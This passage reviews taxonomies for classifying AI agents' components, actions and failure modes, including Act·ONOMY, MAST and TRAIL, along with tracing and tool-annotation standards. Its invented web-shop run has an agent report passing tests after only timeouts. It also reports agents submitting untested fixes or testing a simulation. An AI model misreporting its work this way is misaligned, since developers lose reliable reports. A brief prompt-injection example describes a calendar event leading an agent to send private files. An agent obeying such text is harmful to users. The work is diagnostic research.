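The most detailed component taxonomies concern memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers what memory is for, what form it takes, and how it changes. It divides memory into three types by function. Factual memory records knowledge from interactions with users and the environment, experiential memory helps the agent solve problems better, and working memory manages information during a single task.

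Memories can be hard to classify by content. After a failed attempt, an agent built with the Reflexion method writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Sumers and colleagues call these notes semantic memory and give the example "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", while Nowaczyk says that Reflexion stores them in episodic memory. Both labels are defensible because the note states a fact learned from an episode.

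The choice matters if the agent treats the two kinds of memory differently. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for naming semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a record of an experience should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. In the web shop, the note "the tax module calculates sales tax" should remain until someone moves the code, but "the test server is down" should expire within hours. An agent that kept the second note as long as the first might avoid running tests for weeks.

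Hu and colleagues distinguish three forms of memory. Token-level memory consists of text or similar units that the harness can put into a prompt, parametric memory lies in a model's weights, and latent memory lies in its internal numerical states. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that text is easier to inspect and edit, while latent and parametric memory save the agent from rereading long histories. The form also determines whether a developer can see the memory when debugging. A trace can include a note that the harness inserted into the prompt, but a developer cannot open a model's weights and read what it remembers about the tax module.

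Duration seems to be the simplest way to classify memory. Wang and colleagues compare short-term memory to the text currently in the prompt and long-term memory to an external store that the agent can search. Hu and colleagues argue that the two need not be separate parts. An agent may use a file of notes only during the current task, or load the same file again next week, and only the pattern of reading and writing differs. An annotator therefore can't tell from a diagram of the agent how long a memory lasts, and may not be able to tell from a single run.

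Memory also changes over time, and Hu and colleagues divide this process into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation selects material worth keeping from tool results, reasoning and feedback. Evolution combines that material with existing memories, which may mean merging duplicates, resolving contradictions or deleting entries. Retrieval uses the task and the current situation to find relevant memories for the next decision. Agents need not do all three at every step, and some retrieve memories only once, at the start of a task.

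A common method of retrieval gives every stored item a score and picks the highest. Wang and colleagues write the score as

α × recency + β × relevance + γ × importance

where the developer sets the weights α, β and γ. Generative Agents sets all three to 1. Many other agents set α and γ to 0 and rank items by relevance alone. In the web shop, such an agent might retrieve a two-year-old note about where the tax code used to be and miss yesterday's correction. The memory would contain the right answer, and the fault would lie in the scoring.

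Agents often use crude methods to discard memories. RET-LLM has a fixed-size store and overwrites its oldest entries, while ChatDB can delete entries on a user's command. GITM, another Minecraft agent, waits until it has five successful action sequences for the same subgoal, then condenses them into one plan. Sumers and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had paid little attention to changing and deleting memories. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) made a similar criticism of most work on agent memory.

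Researchers have not settled on one set of dimensions for classifying agent memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies memory by the substrate that holds it, the mechanism by which it works, and its subject (the agent's tasks or its user). *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), which concentrates on the model itself, uses representation, update dynamics and persistence. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) separates taxonomies based on what an agent stores, such as CoALA, from those based on the operations its memory performs. Classifying by operation is usually more useful for debugging. The label "semantic memory failure" could mean that the agent never saved the fact, saved it wrongly, failed to find it or should have deleted it, and each problem needs a different fix.

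### Tool use

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool call as an output from the agent, including a tool's name and arguments, which the tool executes to produce a result. The agent must then interpret that result, so a call can go wrong in four places: the tool's name, the arguments, the execution and the interpretation.

Selection is the choice of a tool, or the decision to do without one. An agent with ten tools can have all their descriptions in its prompt. An agent with thousands must first find the likely candidates, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes this tool retrieval as a separate problem. If retrieval leaves the right tool out of the prompt, even a better model could not choose it.

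Arguments are the details of the request. The web shop agent might choose the right search tool but search for "discount" rather than "tax". An automatic check can reject a malformed argument, such as a word where the tool expects a number, but it would accept "discount" because that is a valid search term.

Execution happens outside the model. In the invented run, the agent chose a suitable test command and wrote it correctly, but the server was down. The agent made its mistake when it read the result, treating three timeouts as a pass, or at least reporting them as one.

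A single category for tool errors would combine all these problems, although some can be much more common than others. In the runs that Barke and colleagues examined, misread output was the critical failure far more often than an invalid call. A developer who responded to a high count of "tool errors" by tightening the call format would have fixed almost none of them.

Nowaczyk recommends building the separation into the agent. A planner decides what to do, a router chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, and the call runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. The router can reject a malformed or forbidden request, and the sandbox limits the damage from a bad one. Because each part keeps its own record, the developer can also see which part let a mistake through.

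### A to-do file

Many agents keep a list of tasks in a file and tick them off as they go. The list is a plan, but it is also a memory, because the file stores information for later. Wang and colleagues apply both labels in discussing the agent DEPS. They give its plans as an example of short-term memory, and discuss under planning how it revises them. They also cite DEPS under action, because it follows its plans.

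*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) would classify the file as external workspace memory, which includes files, databases and logs. Sumers and colleagues draw the boundary between an agent and its environment partly by controllability, so the file would count as internal memory if only the agent could change it, but as part of the environment if the shop's staff could edit it too.

The annotator can avoid the dispute by recording what the file contains, where it is, and who can change it. Suppose the agent in the web shop edits the discount module when it should have edited the tax module. If the list has "change the discount module", the plan was wrong when the agent wrote it, and better storage won't help. If the list has "change the tax module" but the harness left it out of the prompt, the plan was right and the retrieval failed. The edit is the same in both cases, so the annotator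 has to check the file and the prompt to tell them apart.

### A search tool

Searching a collection of documents could count as using a tool or as consulting a memory. Sumers and colleagues use Wikipedia to illustrate the difference. The live site is external because other people may change it without warning, while an offline copy that only the agent may write to can count as internal memory. By this rule, searching for the same article is an external action in one agent and an internal action in another.

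Jiang and colleagues instead reserve the word "agent" for the central model and count retrievers, planners and external memory stores as tools. They study how developers improve agents, and they want to separate changes to the model from changes to everything around it. Grouping memory stores with retrievers makes sense for that purpose, because a developer can improve either one without retraining the model.

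Wissuchek and Zschech rate Deep Research as "passive" on interactivity, below the "tool-using" level, because it only retrieves and summarises information and cannot act on its environment. They count its web access towards its knowledge score instead. A failed web search would therefore count as a tool failure under the other two schemes, but arguably not under this one.

Controllability is probably the most useful of these ideas for debugging, because knowing who could have corrected the information is more informative than labeling its source "tool" or "memory". If the web shop agent relied on an outdated page that someone else maintains, the developer can choose another source or add a check. If it relied on its own outdated note, the developer should look at how the agent updates and deletes its notes.

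### A plan inside the model's reasoning

In some agents, planning is clearly a separate part. *AgentSquare* (2024) describes a planning module that turns a task and any feedback into a list of subtasks. A reasoning module then solves them one by one, and a memory module stores and supplies past observations. Since each module has defined inputs and outputs, a developer can replace the planner without changing the rest.

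Many newer agents have no such module. Hu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, has moved much of reasoning and tool use into the model's weights. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025; since updated), a survey, describes reasoning models that may spend minutes or hours on search and planning before they answer. The harness still manages memory, for example by compressing earlier reasoning and tool results, and supplies skills, which are reusable instructions that may come with code.

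Sumers and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023. They imagined a future model that would list possible actions, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its whole long-term memory in a very long prompt. A still more capable model might do all this without writing any intermediate reasoning. They thought such extreme cases were unlikely in the near future, but suggested that longer prompts could make long-term memory less important and that more powerful reasoning could let agents plan further ahead. They thought CoALA could still help researchers find the same functions inside the model.

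In a reasoning model, "planning" therefore refers to a function rather than a part. An annotator can still ask whether the agent considered the tax module and whether it changed its approach after the timeouts. But the visible reasoning may not match the computation behind the action, and there is no separate planner to replace. The developer can change the prompt, require a written plan, add an external check or use another model, but any of these could affect the agent's tool use as well as its planning. This is one reason to classify what an agent does, as Gao and colleagues do, rather than its parts.

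### How separate the parts are

The argument for component schemes is partly practical. Sumers and colleagues recommend making agents modular, because standard parts would let researchers compare agents and let companies reuse and test components. They say this may be their most important suggestion. Nowaczyk makes the stronger claim that reliability depends primarily on architecture. Clear boundaries between components confine faults, so a developer can strengthen the component that checks results without disturbing the one that plans.

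Nowaczyk supports this mostly with engineering reasoning and examples, such as an imaginary agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. The reasoning is sound for agents that have such boundaries, but Nowaczyk is recommending how to build agents and doesn't show that any given existing agent has these boundaries.

The objection to classifying an agent by its parts is that the parts constantly change each other. Yang and colleagues call their categories of memory, tool use and planning "analytical rather than mutually exclusive". Memory can contain plans and lessons about tools, planning determines when the agent consults its memory or calls a tool, and tool results become new memories that alter the next plan. When a method involves several components, Yang and colleagues assign it to the one it mainly aims to make more efficient. Jiang and colleagues also admit that their classes overlap,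 and sort each method by what it mainly improves.

Sorting by main purpose works for a survey because researchers say what their method is for. It is harder to apply to failures, because someone who labels a failed run has to work out which component mattered most, and that is often what the developer is trying to learn.

The objection applies to some parts more than others. Tool execution and text stores that the harness reads and writes are usually outside the model and leave a record, so a developer can test either on its own. Planning and the interpretation of results, however, increasingly happen in the same stretch of model output. Component labels are therefore more reliable for parts that the harness connects to through a real interface than for work done by the model itself.

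### What a component label tells a debugger

A component label mainly helps a developer decide where to look next when debugging. If the label is "memory retrieval", the developer can check whether the right note existed, what score it received and whether the harness put it into the prompt. If the label is "tool execution", the developer checks the server logs first. In a large company, the label may also determine which team gets the problem.

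Assigning an error to a component doesn't establish its cause. The wrong choice of module in the invented run is a planning error under any of these schemes, but the agent may have planned sensibly from an old, mistaken note or an incomplete search. Replacing the planner wouldn't correct the note or complete the search. Lists of failures organized by component have the same limitation unless they record where an error began separately from where it appeared.

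The developer can test a suspicion by changing one thing and running the task again. If the agent chooses the tax module after the developer removes the old note, the note probably contributed. Agents vary from run to run, so the developer should repeat the task several times with and without the note.

An annotator who labels only existing components also can't attribute a failure to a missing one. Nothing in the web shop agent compared its final report with the test results, so this annotator would blame only the model for the false report. A list of components is more useful here as a checklist. Nowaczyk's list includes a verifier, so a developer who checked the agent against the list would notice that the verifier is missing.

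## Classifying what an agent does

Annotators can classify an agent's actions even if the agent has no separate planner or memory. They can classify an action by the event the software logs, the action's function in the task, or its effect on the world. When the web shop agent runs the tests, the event is a tool call, the function is to check the repair, and there is no effect because a test run leaves the shop unchanged. Software can record events automatically, but someone usually has to interpret the trace to identify an action's function. The effect depends on what the tool does outside the model.

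### Events in the log

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for the data that software records about itself as it runs. The basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined standard names for eight operations. Three are ways of getting output from a model, and the other five are creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool, retrieving data and computing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. Under these conventions, a simple agent's log would consist mostly of model calls and tool executions.

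OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the record of each tool execution to include the operation's name and, if it ended in an error, the type of error, such as a timeout. They recommend recording the tool's name, but the call's arguments and result are optional. Prompts and model outputs are also not recorded by default because they are often long and confidential. With these defaults, the web shop's developer would learn that the agent used an editing tool in step 3, but not which file it edited.

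Event labels need no annotator, so labeling every run is inexpensive. But the labels are consistent only if developers map their software to the names in the same way. One developer might record a document search as a "retrieval" operation, and another as a tool execution with the tool type "datastore". Timeouts can also appear differently in the log. If the harness stops waiting for the tests, the log should show an error. If the test command finishes normally and prints "timed out", the tool call has technically succeeded, so the log may show no error.

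The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. The newer version has operations for planning, workflows and memory. But a planning span appears only if the agent's software marks planning as a separate step, so a plan inside a model's reasoning is still recorded as part of a model call.

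Support for OpenTelemetry is growing. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public test of OpenTelemetry export for Claude-based agents in October. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), connecting a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work.

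### Effects on the world

The best-known labels for effects come from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and client software on the agent's side calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The project's overview of these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the cautious defaults that clients should assume when a server provides no values, and an example of how a client could use each annotation.

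| Annotation | Question about the tool | Assumed answer | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does it leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the request for confirmation |
| Destructive | Can it destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | If yes, warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Can the client repeat a call without further effect? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
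| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | If yes, check the output for untrusted content |

The Model Context Protocol documentation classifies web search as open-world, but not access to the agent's memory. The protocol's four yes-or-no annotations give 16 combinations, but only 10 are meaningful because the destructive and idempotent annotations matter only for tools that change something. When someone proposes a new annotation, the project also asks what a client would do differently because of it. This is similar to testing whether a failure label helps a developer choose a remedy.

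But annotations are only hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so clients must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Many servers don't provide annotations at all. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxes for anything that needs a guarantee, and gives no figures for how often the hints are accurate.

Annotations are also limited because they describe a tool rather than a particular use of it. This matters for coding agents, since a command-line tool can list files, erase them or send them to a stranger. An accurate annotation for such a tool must give the most cautious answer to all four questions, whatever the command. Someone labeling a finished trace can be more precise by answering the four questions for the command the agent ran.

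Actions that are each labeled accurately can still be dangerous in combination. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker might hide instructions in a calendar event that cause the agent to send the attacker private files. Reading a calendar, opening a file and sending a message may each be harmless, so the client has to track what the agent has already read during the session to detect the danger.

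By March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one for secrets and one for unsafe output. The charter of its annotations group also mentions possibly assigning annotations at runtime. That could help with command-line tools, since the annotation could then depend on the command.

### Functions in the task

Act·ONOMY, a detailed hierarchy by Gao and colleagues, tries to classify actions by function. The table shows its ten broad actions and how finely it divides each one.

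| Action | What the agent is doing | Sub-actions | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Exchanging information with users, other agents, tools or its surroundings | 5 | 23 |
| Retrieval | Getting information from documents, databases or the web | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning | Producing new content from information it already has | 9 | 22 |
| Planning | Working out what to do next | 4 | 13 |
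| Evaluating | Judging quality or correctness | 3 | 14 |
| Deciding | Committing to an option, or declining a request | 4 | 4 |
| Executing | Carrying out a plan, or ending the run | 3 | 5 |
| Reflecting | Examining its own errors, results and feedback | 3 | 10 |
| Memory | Storing, updating, discarding or reading saved information | 5 | 13 |
| Learning | Making lasting changes to its knowledge, procedures or model | 5 | 11 |

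Gao and colleagues built the hierarchy from research papers rather than traces. A language model extracted 780 sentences about agents' behaviour from 35 papers published between 2024 and 2026. The researchers reserved 116 sentences from seven papers for testing and dropped 99 from eight off-topic papers, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers.

The initial categories came from CoALA. A language model then matched each description to a category or proposed a new one, and six co-authors reviewed its suggestions. They accepted, renamed or discarded categories and reorganized the list several times. The final version cites 158 descriptions, or about 1.3 for each narrow category. Some sub-actions have no supporting description and were included for theoretical reasons.

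### The invented run under three schemes

The table labels each action in the web shop run in all three ways. The last column describes the action's effect rather than the tool's annotations, which would be the same in every row for a general command-line tool.

| Step | Event | Function in Act·ONOMY | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the bug report | Tool execution | Retrieval | Read-only |
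| 2. Plans to change the wrong module | Model call | Planning | None |
| 3. Edits that module | Tool execution | Executing | Replaces existing code |
| 4. Runs the tests, which time out | Tool execution with a timeout error | Evaluating | Changes nothing in the shop |
| 5. Repeats the command three times | Three tool executions with timeout errors | Evaluating | Repeatable without further effect |
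| 6. Reports that the tests pass, and stops | Model call | Executing (ending the run) | None through a tool |

The event labels show the timeouts and the repetition, but they do not distinguish the plan in step 2 from the false report in step 6. The function labels separate those two steps, but "evaluating" suggests that the agent checked its work, although it learned nothing about the repair. The effect labels identify the only step that changed the code, but they miss the harm in step 6, which occurs because a person believes the report.

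Some function labels are debatable. Step 4 could be grounding instead of evaluating, because Act·ONOMY has a narrow category for executing code under grounding, and one of its examples is a test runner. Step 3 could also be grounding, which includes modifying digital objects.

None of the three schemes' labels would change if the agent had edited the right module, because they describe its actions but not whether those actions were correct. A developer can still combine labels to find suspicious runs, such as those in which an agent changed code, never completed a test afterwards, and then reported success. This search would find the invented run without anyone reading its trace, but someone would still have to discover that the agent had edited the wrong module.

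### From papers to traces

Categories drawn from researchers' prose may not suit traces, because researchers tend to describe what they designed an agent to do and leave out routine steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and there are signs of it in their counts. When they applied Act·ONOMY to 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, reflecting made up 10.8% of the labels, compared with 0.8% to 4.7% in traces from three agents. Executing has only five of the 120 narrow categories, yet it accounted for 17% to 30% of the labels in those traces. The shares need not match, since a paper may describe once an action that an agent performs hundreds of times. Still, the hierarchy has many categories for reasoning and few for the actions a coding agent spends much of its time on.

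The SWE-agent paper had earlier sorted its coding agent's commands into reproducing the bug, finding the file, finding the line, editing and submitting. These categories would not suit a flight-booking agent, but they would be more useful to the web shop's developer, who needs to know that the agent never reproduced the bug.

Annotators also find traces harder to label than sentences from papers. The table gives the kappa values that Gao and colleagues measured.

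| Level | Two people, 20 sentences from papers | Two people, 90 passages from traces | Each of three models with human labels, 36 passages | Three models with each other, 523 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| Narrow category | Not reported | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The figures for papers come from two of the authors, who had already practiced on an earlier batch of 15 sentences. On that batch, they reached only 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing ambiguous definitions and added rules for borderline cases. Twenty sentences are also too few to test 46 sub-actions.

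On traces, labelers still agree well on the ten broad actions, but not on the narrow categories. Two people chose the same narrow category for only 30% of the passages. The models agreed with each other on narrow categories far more often than they agreed with people. They may apply the definitions more consistently or share the same mistakes. The models' agreement figures cover only passages that all three models labeled, so they exclude disagreements about which passages to label. Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparisons of broad actions, but that finer interpretation and diagnosis need more validation.

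### What an agent writes and what it does

Act·ONOMY's labels also depend on the agent's visible reasoning. Gao and colleagues' trace-labeling tool splits each turn into an observation, a thought and an action. A language model then selects and labels passages from the thought and the action, so the agent can receive a label for something it wrote about but didn't do.

In one run, SWE-agent was trying to repair Django, a framework for building websites. After changing the code, it wrote that "it would be prudent to test" the changes, noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted its work anyway. The tool labeled the remark about testing as evaluating, so a count of evaluating labels would include a test that never took place.

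In another example from the study, HyperAgent, a multi-agent system for software engineering, could not run Django's own tests, so its agents wrote a small simulation of the relevant code and tested that instead. The simulation passed. "Evaluating" is a fair label for this, but it doesn't show that the check was weak, since the agents never tested the real program.

An agent's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its action either. Gao and colleagues call a profile an interpretation of what an agent did and recommend reading it alongside the traces. Comparing agents makes the problem worse, because an agent that writes long explanations gives the tool more to label than one that goes straight to its next command. An agent whose reasoning is hidden might appear to plan very little. Reporting labels from thoughts and actions separately would help, and the tool already separates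 the two.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the "submit anyway, without verifying" pattern in 32 other SWE-agent runs. They found it in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved runs. This is weak evidence of a link with failure, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three if the pattern were unrelated to the outcome. The search also relied on narrow categories, the least reliable level. None of the four that defined the pattern in the Django run is among the published 120, so the tool presumably proposed them itself, as it can when no existing category fits.

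The difference was clearer for reflection, which made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of unresolved runs and 2.8% in the last three turns of resolved ones, although its share over whole runs was about the same for both. An agent in trouble near the end of a run has more to reflect on, so this difference does not mean that reflection is harmful.

### Differences between agents or between tasks

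To compare agents, Gao and colleagues labeled 100 public traces each from HyperAgent, SWE-agent and AG2, a general framework for multi-agent systems.

| | AG2 | HyperAgent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths word problems | Software repairs | Software repairs and new features |
| Executing | 20.3% | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Grounding | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Reflecting | 0.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

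An agent's profile varies little between samples of its traces. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew separate samples of 25 traces and measured the distance between their profiles, where 0 means identical. Typical distances were 0.06 to 0.07 between samples from the same agent and 0.15 to 0.24 between samples from different agents. But each agent had its own set of tasks, so the tasks could have produced the differences between agents. AG2 had the highest share of evaluating, at 13.6%, and Gao and colleagues note that the maths problems and instructions to verify answers may explain it.

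HyperAgent and SWE-agent are more comparable because both repair software. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's labels and 15.7% of SWE-agent's. None of the 100 HyperAgent runs resolved its task, so the difference may reflect failure rather than design, as an agent may spend a larger share of its run reasoning when it has to work out why each attempt went wrong. In the two SWE-agent runs that Gao and colleagues examined closely, reasoning accounted for 22 of 53 labels in the failed run and 9 of 33 in the successful one.

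Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both agents the same tasks and model, then comparing successful runs and failed runs separately. A developer testing two versions of one agent can do this easily. If the share of evaluating falls sharply when only the prompt changes, the new prompt is the likely cause. The developer can then read a few traces to see whether the agent has stopped running tests or only stopped writing about them.

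## Lists of failure modes drawn from traces

Researchers have classified agents' failures by reading large numbers of traces, noting what went wrong and grouping their notes into failure modes. A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which a run departs from what its users intended. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the most widely used list of failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They wanted to know why teams of agents often do little better than a single agent. The open-source teams they tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system.

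### How MAST came about

Cemri and colleagues collected 150 traces from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs software, and AG2 mostly solved maths problems. The researchers built the fifth system for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In this system, a supervisor directs one specialised agent per app.

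Six experts each spent over 20 hours reading these traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They followed grounded theory, a method from social research that derives categories from the material instead of a prior hypothesis. They wrote a short description of each problem, compared it with earlier cases, and gradually combined similar descriptions. The experts stopped when further traces gave them no new kinds of failure. This stopping rule, like that of Nickerson and colleagues, depends on the sample, which here covered five systems.

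Three experts then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they separately labeled five traces, discussed their disagreements, and reworded, merged, added or dropped modes. The discussions took about ten hours. The table lists the 14 modes in the latest version.

| Failure mode | What the annotator looks for | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
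| 1.2 Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps its role, for example by behaving like another agent | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have completed | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
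| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.4%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Failing to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.9% |
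| 2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague contributed | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Work ends before agents have met the objectives or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all of the checks on their work | 8.2% |
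| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check something important, but badly | 9.1% |

In one trace, an AG2 agent had to work out how much John spent at a market. It correctly calculated $4,500, but then answered with how much money he had left. The experts labeled this task derailment, and also incomplete verification because nobody caught the mistake. Unawareness of termination conditions occurred in another run, when the assistant rightly objected that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it and the other agent kept telling it to continue. An AppWorld agent failed to ask for clarification when it used a password instead of the access token it needed.

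The category headings can be misleading. Nearly two thirds of the labels under inter-agent misalignment are for task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch, which by definition can occur with only one agent. A team that finds many failures in this category might therefore fix the wrong thing if it redesigns how its agents communicate.

### Agreement on MAST labels

In the final rounds, the three experts reached an average kappa of 0.88. That is high, but the rounds covered only 15 traces, and the experts had just rewritten the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 on OpenManus and Magentic-One, a fairer test because neither system had been used to build the list. The paper's method section attributes the 0.79 to human annotators, while its introduction attributes it to the judge model.

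The judge was OpenAI's o1. It received the trace, the definitions of the failure modes and some labeled examples, and marked each mode as present or absent. Measured against the experts' labels on held-out traces, it had a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of 94%. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58.

The accuracy figure makes the judge look better than it is because most modes are absent from most traces. Judging from the published scores, the experts answered "present" in only about 16% of their decisions, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have been about 84% accurate. Recall and precision are more informative. The judge, o1, found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. Labeling with the judge was also cheap, at an average of $1.80 per trace.

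Some failure modes often occur together, and the highest correlation between two modes was 0.63. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge may confuse modes that look alike but have different causes.

### The larger dataset

Cemri and colleagues used the judge to extend the collection to 1,642 traces from seven systems. They publish a "prevalence" for each mode, but these figures are shares of all labels, since they add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of the labels, so the share of runs that contain it must be higher.

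Weak models contribute heavily to these totals. The dataset includes 200 runs of two systems on CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and these runs received an average of 6.9 labels each. Another 200 runs of the same systems on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 2.5 labels each.

A run can also receive a failure label and still complete its task. Cemri and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the outcomes of 60 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. They describe unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding as critical because these modes appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But their percentages correspond to only 4 and 2 of the 38 failed runs, and none of the 22 successful ones, which is too few to rule out chance. Disobeying the task specification was more common in MetaGPT's successful runs (4 of 12) than in its failed ones (3 of 18). Weak verification also appeared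 in many successful runs, some of which may have succeeded by luck.

### Changing the systems

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix some of the failures they diagnosed. For AG2, they rewrote the prompt and added a section on checking the answer. Separately, they reorganised the team into a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation. They tested each version six times on 200 maths problems.

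"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" reports that a subordinate agent in ChatDev ended discussions before the chief executive agent had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for edge cases. In a separate version, they made the workflow repeat until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. They tested the changes on 32 small programming tasks, such as writing a chess game, and on HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems.

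| Version | AG2, GPT-4 | AG2, GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New organisation | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, means 13 working programs instead of 8. Cemri and colleagues report repeated runs only for AG2, so some of ChatDev's improvement may be luck. For AG2, both changes produced statistically significant gains with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4 the new organisation did not.

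The trials show that a system's design can matter even when the model stays the same. They are weaker evidence for the taxonomy, because no comparison group tried to improve the systems without it. An experienced developer who had read a few failed runs might have added a verifier without the taxonomy.

Counting labels could also have misled Cemri and colleagues. The judge found fewer failures after both kinds of change, and they conclude from its counts that reorganising worked better than new prompts in both systems. But AG2 solved more problems with the new prompts than after reorganising, by about four points on GPT-4 and a negligible margin on GPT-4o. The team accepts that the overall gains were modest and that reliable systems will need deeper changes.

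### From 18 modes to 14

An earlier workshop version of MAST had 18 failure modes in four categories, while the later version has 14 modes. The number depends on which distinctions the taxonomy's builders consider worth making and which ones annotators can apply, so it reflects how the list was made more than how agents fail.

Revisions to MAST also make results harder to combine. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives MAST's category shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and calls the first category "specification issues". Both the figures and the name differ from the latest version and apparently come from an older one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three observed failures with MAST and finds no clear counterpart for one of them. It names mode 2.4 as the closest, describing it as agents reaching different interpretations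 of the same target. In the latest version, 2.4 is information withholding, so a reader who had only the code would look up the wrong failure.

### Errors at points within a trace

MAST labels show that a failure occurred but not where in the run, which may be thousands of lines long. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators locate errors by working through each trace one span, or logged operation, at a time. For each error, the annotators recorded the span, category, evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). They also rated each whole trace from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, adherence to instructions and plan quality.

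The taxonomy has 20 categories in three groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text-only hallucination; tool-related hallucination; poor information retrieval; misinterpreting a tool's output; incorrect problem identification; wrong tool selection; formatting error; not following instructions |
| System execution | Incorrect tool definition; faulty environment setup; rate limiting; authentication error; service error; resource not found; resource exhaustion; timeout |
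| Planning and coordination | Poor handling of context; resource abuse, such as repeated tool calls; goal deviation; poor orchestration of subtasks |

Unlike MAST, TRAIL has many categories for problems outside the model, and it covers single agents as well as teams. Its 148 traces come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs from GitHub. The annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

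Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total, partly because Deshpande and colleagues added constraints for the software traces, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. Annotators rated about 44% of the errors in these two categories as low impact. System execution errors were rare, though Deshpande and colleagues note that they can be catastrophic and hard to recover from.

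They describe agreement between annotators as high but give no kappa. Reviewers checked 63 traces that others had annotated and changed about 5% of the spans. That figure may overstate agreement, because checking someone's labels is easier than producing the same ones independently, and most spans contain no error. If all the changes were to spans with errors, the reviewers revised roughly one in six of those spans. The most frequently revised categories included resource abuse and text-only hallucination.

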